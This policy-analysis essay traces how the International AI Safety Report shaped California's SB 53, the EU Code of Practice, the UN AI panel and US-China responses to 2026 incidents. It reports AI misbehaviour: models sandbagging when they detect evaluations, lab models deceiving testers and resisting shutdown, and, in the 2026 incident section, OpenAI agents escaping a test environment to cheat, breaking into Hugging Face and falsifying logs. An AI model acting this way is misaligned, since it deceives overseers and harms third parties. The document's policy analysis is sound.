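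**Incident reporting.** Wiener's original bill did not include a duty to report incidents, but the law does. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended one under the name "adverse event reporting". Some of them had helped write a proposal by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, and the group built on it. They also drew on existing American systems that let aviation staff report safety incidents confidentially to NASA and doctors report possible vaccine side effects to a system run by two health agencies. They wanted reporting to be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They proposed starting with a narrow definition of an incident, because broad definitions in other fields had produced too many reports to be useful.

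The Singapore Consensus proposed a similar system and made the same comparison with aviation, but it can't be the source, because it came out in May 2025 and the Californian draft already had a chapter on adverse event reporting in March. The design didn't come from the International AI Safety Report either, but the report did supply part of the argument, since Bommasani and colleagues presented incident reporting as a way to fill the gaps in evidence that Bengio's team had described.

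California would probably have required incident reports without the International AI Safety Report, since the federal committee had already recommended them and SB 1047 had contained reporting requirements. The governor's experts seem to have mattered more, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and could less easily reject duties that his own advisers had recommended. The advisers could have made the same case without citing the report, but the citation showed that the concern about missing evidence was shared outside California.

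**Published safety frameworks.** The rival explanation, that legislators took the idea from the companies, is stronger here. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to write a framework for their models, follow it and publish it on their websites. Leading companies were already publishing such documents. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as a voluntary source of transparency about safety practices. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. Such a law benefits companies that keep their promises, because competitors can no longer save money by breaking theirs.

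SB 1047, which predates the first full edition of the Report, would also have required developers to adopt comprehensive safety measures. The Senate analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's sponsors. The framework requirement thus has at least three likely sources outside the International AI Safety Report, which described existing company frameworks.

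Newsom's signing statement contains a smaller example of uptake. Bommasani and colleagues had written that California could provide "a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states and spoke of "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". The phrase is distinctive and he had commissioned their report, so coincidence is unlikely. This is the third level, the adoption of wording, although the wording expresses a political ambition and not a finding about risk.

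### The EU Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, though signing is not conclusive proof that they do. The Code has three separately written chapters. According to the European Commission, the transparency and copyright chapters are open to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

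Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) are the three chairs and six vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, they write that the Commission appointed them as independent experts nine months before the Code was published. That puts their appointment in about October 2024, so Bengio worked on the Code while his team was still writing the first edition of the Report.

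Others also worked on both projects. Daniel Privitera, one of Bengio's vice-chairs, was in the writing group for the Second Key Update that November, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired another of the Code's working groups, was a senior adviser on the update. The acknowledgements in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also include Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, for his comments. Anka Reuel of Stanford contributed to both the Code and the Californian report.

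Despite these links, the safety chapter does not name the Report, the Singapore Consensus or the Seoul commitments, though its drafters were willing to name other outside work. They mention a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, as an example of useful guidance. They also require companies compiling their list of risks to consider relevant information from initiatives such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the EU's AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for that purpose.

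The similar list of risks could still indicate influence. Every company that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The first edition of the Report covers all four, but Samwald and colleagues give another source. They refer to "international approaches" as described in the AI Act, citing its recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law. That recital mentions deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The clearest borrowing is therefore from the Declaration, which governments agreed more than a year before the first full edition of the Report.

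The Code's vocabulary also comes from the law. All four of its specified risks are "systemic", because the AI Act uses that term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant effect on the EU market. The Report does not count cyberattacks or biological weapons among its "systemic risks". The Code's drafters had to follow the Act, so this difference does not prove that the Report had no influence on them. An official who uses both documents could easily misread one of them.

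**Safety frameworks.** Under the Code, a company must write a "Safety and Security Framework" that sets measurable levels of dangerous capability, including at least one its model has not reached. The framework describes the safeguards needed at each level and estimates when a future model will pass the highest level the company's models have reached so far. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework, and review the framework at least once a year. It has to publish at most a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk, which is a weaker requirement than California's.

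The basic design comes from the companies. Before the Code, Anthropic already required stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google had a comparable threshold for cyberattacks and an "early warning" level below it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done. The Code itself defines "best practice" as what the providers of such models accept as best, and often asks companies to go further. The first edition of the Report only described the companies' existing practice.

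Company practice explains the rules on independent evaluators less well. In January 2025, Bengio's team found that outside evaluators usually needed more time and better access than companies gave them. The Code requires companies to have qualified outsiders test their models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or a search finds nobody qualified. Evaluators must get enough time, with 20 business days given as a suitable minimum in most cases, and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, companies must also give outside researchers free access for testing, and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the researchers follow certain rules.

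The best case for the Report's influence on the Code is that these provisions answer its finding quite closely and its chair, Bengio, helped to draft them. But others had complained about the same problem earlier. Bommasani and colleagues mention a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for independent testing. Samwald and colleagues could have taken the idea from there, or from their own experience as researchers. Without drafting notes or a citation, the evidence shows only that Bengio could have carried the finding from the Report to the Code.

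The Code also counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and it requires companies to use methods that reduce this risk. Bommasani and colleagues had discussed the same evidence in June 2025, but the Report's team first presented the new findings in October. Policy drafters learned about this research directly and did not need the Key Update. This is a limited achievement for the scientific channel, since most countries cannot appoint specialists like these to draft their rules.

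The Code in turn influenced the scientific document. Bengio, Clare and colleagues include the Code in their survey of rules for AI and note that company frameworks are sometimes called "Safety and Security Frameworks", the Code's own term. The Code does not openly cite their document.

**Precaution.** The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, especially for risks where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and calls on companies to consider where current trends in AI development will lead. For example, it includes manipulation among its four risks and obliges companies to assess it, although Bengio's team had found little evidence on AI-driven influence campaigns. Bengio could only describe the evidence dilemma as chair of the Report, but as a chair of the Code he could help decide how to resolve it.

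This evidence does not justify classifying the Code as an official use of the Report. The drafters do not mention the Report, so it does not reach even the first level, and the match on outside testing is too weak to establish the third. The Commission chose the Report's chair, Bengio, to help write its rules, perhaps partly because of his work on the interim edition of May 2024. But he had won the Turing Award long before, and the Commission might have picked him anyway.

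### Australia, Kenya and other countries

Australia uses the First Key Update openly but modestly. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the update's findings on its website and names the country's adviser on the panel, Liming Zhu of the national research agency CSIRO. It also draws its own conclusion, that the update points to "the need for more work on governing the use of AI". Bengio's team could not have written that sentence, and the department does not say what the work should be. This goes slightly beyond a mention, but the department does not cite a finding to support a particular policy.

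The Kenyan launch of the 2026 edition was held at Daystar University, and The Standard does not mention any government role in it. The newspaper clearly explained the evidence dilemma, including the danger of regulating the wrong things, and reported the finding that AI adoption was still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But it wrote that the Report "proposes" safeguards against cyberattacks, such as finding weaknesses before attackers do, although the Report only reviews such methods. A launch like this can inform students and journalists, and perhaps officials later, but it does not yet mean that policymakers are using the Report.

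The British and Indian ministers' forewords count only as mentions. No official document from India, Korea, China or the US Congress is known to cite the Report or the Singapore Consensus as evidence for a policy. For Korea and China this is weak evidence of absence, because much of their policy material is not in English. Similar wording is also poor evidence of influence. China's official AI Safety Governance Framework deals with some of the same risks as the Report, but Chinese experts have long discussed those risks themselves, and the Second Key Update cites the Chinese framework rather than the reverse.

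| Text or event | Government adviser on the panel? | Highest level of uptake shown for the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Californian expert report, June 2025 | Federal US adviser, none for the state | Structure adopted |
| Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, 2025 | Federal US adviser, none for the state | Cited as evidence |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Federal US adviser, none for the state | Indirect, through the Californian report |
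| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes | None; influence through Bengio possible |
| Australian web page, October 2025 | Yes | Mentioned |
| British and Indian ministers' forewords to the 2026 edition | Yes | Mentioned |
| Launch at Daystar University, Kenya, 2026 | Yes | None by government |

Every official use in the table comes from a country that had an adviser on the panel at the time, and none has come to light from a country without one. But the details do not suggest that a seat on the panel leads governments to use the Report. The strongest use came from California, which had no adviser of its own, and Saif M. Khan, the federal nominee, is not named as an author or reviewer of the Californian report. The EU had an adviser, but its Code does not cite the Report. Most countries on the panel attended the Bletchley summit, and governments interested enough in AI to attend were probably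 more likely to use such a document anyway.

The Californian texts also cannot show whether the American withdrawal reduced the Report's influence, because they all date from 2025, when the United States probably still had a nominee. A better test will come if another state legislature takes up the subject and has to decide whether to cite the 2026 edition. State legislators do not need federal permission to use a scientific report, and some may be pleased to cite one that the federal government has turned away from.

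### Why nobody has a reliable count

No study seems to have counted policy citations of the Report or the Singapore Consensus. A count would be useful, but simply searching for the titles would give misleading results. Bommasani and colleagues usually call the Report "the International Scientific Report on AI", so a search for its official title would miss most of their references to it. The Assembly committee used the official title and quoted the same passage on the evidence dilemma as Bommasani and colleagues. Its staff may have read the original, or they may have found the passage through the Californian experts and looked up the source. A count would treat the two quotations as independent, though one may have led to the other.

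Counting citations would also weight them all equally. The Australian department's web page and the Californian report would each count once, although the Californian experts based part of their argument for new legal duties on the Report, while the Australian department mainly summarised the First Key Update. The EU Code would count zero times even if Bengio had persuaded his fellow drafters to adopt a finding from his own team. Interviews with drafters or annotated earlier versions of the texts could settle some of these cases. The Code went through at least three drafts before publication, so a researcher could check when the rules on outside testing first appeared and whether they changed after the Report came out in January 2025.

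## Scientific panels that governments approve: the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

None of the expert documents described so far needed government approval. Sunak took the idea for the International AI Safety Report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but he left out the IPCC's requirement that member governments approve its summaries line by line. The UN General Assembly also left this out when it created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's members but has no say over their text.

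### How governments approve an IPCC summary

In each round of work, the IPCC's scientists write long reports on the physical climate, the effects of warming and the ways to limit it. Each report has a short Summary for Policymakers, which is the most widely read part. Governments agree on the outline, and the authors then draft on their own. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), experts review the first draft, experts and governments the second, and governments alone the third. Delegates and authors then meet to go through the summary line by line.

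The meeting usually takes a week, as De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on her observation of IPCC sessions. The authors sit on a podium, and any delegation can object to a sentence. If a few object, they discuss it with the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall. If many object, they move to a separate room, where a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country lead the discussion. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If the disagreement persists, the delegates can record it in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

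The authors have some power to resist, because a change made without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, an author himself, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

Governments only "accept" the chapters of the full IPCC reports. IPCC (2024) defines acceptance as agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line. Governments could in principle do the same for a long report on AI.

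### What approval buys and what it costs

Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. In 2009 the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck notes that diplomats generally expect governments not to dispute approved statements in other negotiations. Campaigners have also used the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

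In 2018, after governments had approved the summary of the IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5 °C, the Trump administration had a statement put in the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. Approval had not committed them to the findings, but the United States evidently thought other countries would take its approval as endorsement, since it felt the need for a statement. It could leave the International AI Safety Report in 2026 much more quietly, by not having a nominee on the advisory panel.

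The most obvious drawback of government approval is the time it takes. In *The Politics of Approval* (2024), Hughes recounts that the first synthesis meeting, in 1990, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the podium. Sessions have not become much shorter since. Katharine Mach, who led a study of the process, told Inside Climate News that discussions often go on through the last few nights (*Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*).

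Government approval can also soften the wording. All 195 member countries had to approve the summary of the IPCC's latest full assessment, and delegates changed it in March 2023. Some wanted to weaken or remove references to the environmental harm from burning fossil fuels and eating meat, and to add support for capturing carbon dioxide. According to press reports collected in Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, countries that produce fossil fuels and meat often won the changes they wanted. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Norway, an oil producer, forced one change. The United States opposed a sentence, requested by India, Bolivia and China, about transferring technology to other countries.

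Some press reports claimed that the changes contradicted the scientific evidence. That seems unlikely, because the authors had the power to refuse them. More likely, authors under pressure to finish agreed to vaguer sentences than they would have written themselves. A senior American official defended the final summary, saying it was clear about the critical message.

In an earlier dispute, over a 2014 summary, several governments wanted to leave out a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both affected their positions in the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Authors complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

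### Why some assessments are influential

Researchers attribute the IPCC's influence to more than government approval. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, who also led the writing of the Californian report, argues that scientific agreement must be legitimate and credible for governments to act on it. He calls agreement legitimate if the participants are experts and scientists can easily take part, and credible if it rests on evidence and nobody has coerced the experts. He thinks the IPCC does well on both, partly because it selects authors for expertise, region, gender and discipline and uses fixed terms for levels of uncertainty.

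Hughes puts more weight on the IPCC's connection to the UN climate negotiations. Negotiators ask for reports, argue over them and take the results back into the talks. For example, they invited the IPCC to write the 1.5 °C report, although scientists had shown little interest in that target before the Paris Agreement. The report then helped establish it as a goal for both research and negotiation. But negotiators do not always accept the IPCC's work. In Bali, they discussed and rejected an IPCC table suggesting how rich and developing countries might share emission cuts.

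Governments have no comparable treaty negotiations on AI, so an approved summary of AI risks would have fewer negotiations to inform. The evidence on approval is also weaker than its reputation suggests. *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries*, the abstract of a systematic study, notes that earlier discussion consisted largely of anecdotes and personal views.

### How the UN panel was appointed

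The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote, and set its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must publish a report each year that is useful for policy but "non-prescriptive", and may not cover military uses of AI.

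António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recommended the 40 members of the UN panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants. Three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Governments could nominate people, but Guterres only had to give their nominations "due consideration".

The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026. The United States requested a recorded vote, which passed 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states have no recorded position. Newsday reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

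The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the UN had not chosen the members transparently. The panel had not yet met, so she had no findings to object to. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected that the member nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. Two Americans serve on the panel even though their government voted against it.

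The vote came nine days after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared without an American nominee. The Trump administration nevertheless stayed in the network of government AI institutes, which it regarded as an American achievement.

### Who adopts the text

The UN panel's members approve its reports. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a broad consensus, does not expect any member to endorse every point, and says that the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The 117 states that voted for the list of scientists therefore did not commit themselves to anything those scientists might write.

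| | IPCC summary | UN panel | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | Member governments | UN General Assembly | British government |
| Who chooses the authors | The IPCC's elected bureau | Secretary-general and General Assembly | The chair |
| Who settles the text | Governments and authors together | The 40 members | The chair |
| Can a government get a sentence removed? | Yes, if the others agree to drop it | No | No |

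Governments have some control over the future of the UN panel on AI. The General Assembly may decide at a review in 2027 whether to continue it, so a panel that offended enough governments could lose its mandate. This control is weaker than line-by-line approval, but members who want the panel to survive may still take that risk into account.

### The preliminary report and catastrophic risk

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report came out on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had created along with the panel.

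**Loss of control.** The panel was more alarming than Bengio's team had been in February. It warned that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions. It said the risk grows significantly as developers give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it.

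Both groups relied largely on laboratory experiments in which models deceived their testers or tried to avoid being shut down. But the February edition also stated that existing systems could not escape human control, and that some experts found such a loss of control implausible. The report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes neither point, although the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. The panel may have left them out to save space, since its report had to cover topics from farming to children's rights. A minister who read only the UN report would still think experts agree more than they do.

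The panel had newer evidence on cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser, fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. Like Bengio's team, the panel noted that the ability to find such flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

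The panel was more cautious about biological weapons, which it listed among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It accepted that AI is reducing the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents but called the extent of the risk "poorly understood". The February edition contains much more detail, including the results of an uplift study. The UN panel also had to leave out military programmes.

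The two reports do not independently confirm each other, because Bengio leads both and the panel cites the February edition in at least seven places, including for the evidence dilemma. The panel's report brings the findings to more governments but adds little evidence for them.

The panel also came closer to giving advice than its mandate suggests. Its members wrote that action is needed on AI agents and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. IPCC delegates, who check each summary for wording that prescribes policy, would probably have objected to both statements.

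### Did UN backing change how governments responded?

UN backing guarantees the panel an audience. Its co-chairs present the annual report at the Global Dialogue and can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Bengio's team has no such right, and it presented its findings at the Paris summit mostly in side events.

The panel also seems easier for governments to mention than the International AI Safety Report. The signatories in Paris referred to the planned panel but not to the report. The panel did not exist yet and had no findings, so the signatories were probably drawn to the UN's standing.

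At the launch, Guterres told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). This argument from ownership is weaker here than for the IPCC, because a government can answer that it never agreed to the text. In China, the state news agency publicized Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), but this coverage is not a policy based on the finding.

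UN backing seems to have made the American response worse. The United States had left the International AI Safety Report without a public explanation, but it publicly opposed the UN panel and gave its reasons. It is too early to judge whether the panel has influenced other governments' decisions. Its next annual report is due for a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The chairs of that Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which could give the panel a modest version of the IPCC's connection to negotiations.

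### Would approval work for AI?

Government approval would slow an AI report, mostly because of the rounds of review before the approval meeting, which itself takes only a week or two. The IPCC publishes a full assessment roughly every five to six years. Even at the slower end of the UN panel's estimate, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would double eight times in five years. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a much faster schedule, with working groups reporting twice a year and first publishing their reports as preliminary drafts.

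The harder problem is what governments would agree to. The governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China, accepted a text that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". If they had to approve a summary on loss of control, they might delete the subject or reduce it to a sentence that nobody could dispute. The declaration is not an exact comparison, because IPCC delegates work from a scientific report whose authors can refuse changes. But many climate findings rest on decades of published research, while much of the evidence on AI is recent, comes from companies and has not been peer reviewed. A delegate would therefore have better arguments for removing a finding about AI than for removing one about climate.

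One compromise would be to keep the scientists' reports fast and independent, and ask governments every few years to approve a short list of findings that have held up. The first list could cover cyberattacks, where the evidence is stronger than it is for loss of control. Governments could also formally "accept" a full report as balanced, as they do with the IPCC's chapters, which would give them some ownership of the report without letting them rewrite it.

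### One AI report or two

One argument for merging the two reports is that a single report would have more authority. The General Assembly has 193 members, while only 29 countries have an adviser on the International AI Safety Report, so many poorer countries have no part in it. Merging would also save experts' time and make it harder for governments to quote whichever report suits them. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts to build a scientific consensus can fragment it, but he considers the International AI Safety Report a review of evidence, not an effort to reach agreement. He also wrote his paper before the UN panel was formed, and wanted NeurIPS, the AI research conference, to build the consensus.

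One reason to keep both the UN panel and Bengio's team is that they work on different subjects. The UN panel has to cover jobs, languages, human rights and the environment, which leaves it little room to detail how researchers test a model for dangerous abilities. Bengio's team can provide those details, and the panel can cite them. De Pryck mentions a similar proposal for climate change, in which separate bodies free of government influence would handle the most controversial political questions.

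Having two reports also protects against political changes. The British-backed report could continue if the United States persuaded other countries to weaken the UN panel at the 2027 review, and the UN panel would remain if Britain stopped paying for its report. This protection would be stronger if the two had different chairs and relied less on the same sources.

It seems better to keep both, at least until the 2027 review. The two groups could reduce the risk of confusion by explaining where they differ, starting with loss of control. Governments would then know whether the UN panel left out the sceptical experts for lack of space or because its members no longer found their arguments convincing.

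## Governments' response to the AI agent incidents of 2026

Ten days after the UN panel released its preliminary report, AI agents built with OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with the usual safeguards off, but nobody had told them to attack another company. According to the news site Infobae, they left their isolated test environment to cheat on the test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By 21 September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during security tests, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

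### What the scientists had described beforehand

The second edition of the Report, published five months before the Hugging Face break-in, had already described most of the elements of such an incident, including laboratory models that deceived their testers and a real intrusion that was largely automated. But Bengio's team knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out entirely on its own. A minister who read the Report in February would have learned that such an incident was conceivable, but not that it might happen that summer.

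Because the Report is a literature review, it is fairer to judge it by whether it helped readers understand the break-in afterwards than by whether it described the event in advance. It does better by that standard. One of its three conditions for a loss of control was a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. In July the test itself provided that opportunity, because OpenAI had removed the safeguards and the isolation failed.

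The break-in still did not meet the first edition's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control, though slowly. The attack took place on 11–13 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) records that the company traced it to its own agents only on 20 July.

The Singapore Consensus, which gives the example of a system that cheated on programming tests, matches the apparent motive of cheating on a test more closely than the Report does. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had also named seriously damaging cyberattacks by an AI system acting alone as a red line. An official would have had to read all three documents to find the laboratory evidence, the motive and the prohibition.

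### Washington and Beijing resume their talks

The idea of an emergency channel between the United States and China predates every edition of the Report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced of the need for one when they met the Americans at Woodside, near San Francisco, in 2023. Official talks followed in Switzerland in 2024 and went badly. Four people who were there told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

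Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The two governments did agree in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found that it was not particularly interested.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because the model had found security flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI.

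The leaders agreed to the dialogue two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the agent incidents can't have caused it, though they may have made it more urgent. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published on 3 September, Xiao (2026) mentioned the growing number of incidents when she called it remarkable that the two countries had held no official AI dialogue for more than two years. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

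US and Chinese negotiators met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told reporters there that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua). China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), and the agenda also included tariffs.

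Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in a Yonhap story in the Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three staff members of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

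The passages Yonhap quoted do not mention the Report, the Singapore Consensus or any of their authors, and the Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, doesn't either. On this evidence, the dialogue does not reach even the lowest level of uptake.

### What would count as an incident

The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack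 that shuts down a hospital.

Their proposals and Bessent's would give different answers for the incidents of 2026:

| Incident | Bessent: threat to national security | Triolo: unauthorised access in either country | Chan: serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, an American company | Debatable | Report | Probably no report |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health data portal | Probably no report | No report | Probably no report |
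| Hypothetical: a Chinese company's agent shuts down an American hospital by accident | Probably report | Report | Report |

Of the three thresholds, only Triolo's clearly covers the year's best-known incident. None clearly covers the Australian incident, because Australia is not a party to the channel. The international pilot that Singapore's prime minister proposed in October could fill that gap, since any interested country could join.

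Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California has had such a law since 2025, but companies there report to a state office, not to the federal government. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

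Two rivals can set up an incident channel more easily than they can agree on how dangerous AI is. A Chinese official who still considers runaway AI a theoretical concern can report that an agent got into a foreign network. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations could allow.

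### The exchange due in November

Yonhap took the promise of another exchange "by November" to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

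Officials also seem to have planned a separate meeting. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as due that month in an opinion piece for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. No report that it took place has come to light.

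The planned exchange of testing methods is the part of the dialogue closest to the scientists' work. The Singapore Consensus had named certain risk evaluations as a promising subject for cooperation between rivals. Bessent's officials will face a problem it left unresolved, which is that sharing a good test of hacking ability also gives the other side some knowledge of hacking. There is no sign that Bessent took the idea from the Consensus, and the American institute CAISI had by then spent two years comparing tests with its partners.

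Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 had similarly asked governments to require safety checks before release. Such requirements would go well beyond the channel, which operates only after something has gone wrong.

### A channel but no global rules

Trump has rejected international control of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. At the Shenzhen summit he called for some care, saying "we have to watch it". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations. He may have meant national ones.

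The channel fits his position fairly well, because it doesn't restrict what American companies may build or give any international body authority. Seven months after voting against the UN panel, partly over the influence of authoritarian governments, the administration agreed to exchange warnings directly with Beijing. The administration was evidently more worried about Chinese influence over a common institution than about a bilateral arrangement that either side can ignore.

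The United States and China were still competing. On 16 November, three days before their leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government with this view has good reason to want warnings of accidents but little reason to accept a common limit on development.

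After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent also announced an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included it, and the Chinese account refers only to human control of AI in general. The word "major" also leaves room for automated decisions about single strikes. The scientific channels contributed little to this understanding, since the UN panel is not allowed to cover military uses and the Bletchley and Paris summits covered only civil ones. The agreement reached in Peru in 2024 is a closer precedent.

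### The Security Council, the White House accord and the open letter

Company leaders took a large part in the other responses that September. On 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. They knew what had happened inside their own companies, while Bengio's team had to wait for someone to publish it, but they also had a commercial interest in how governments responded.

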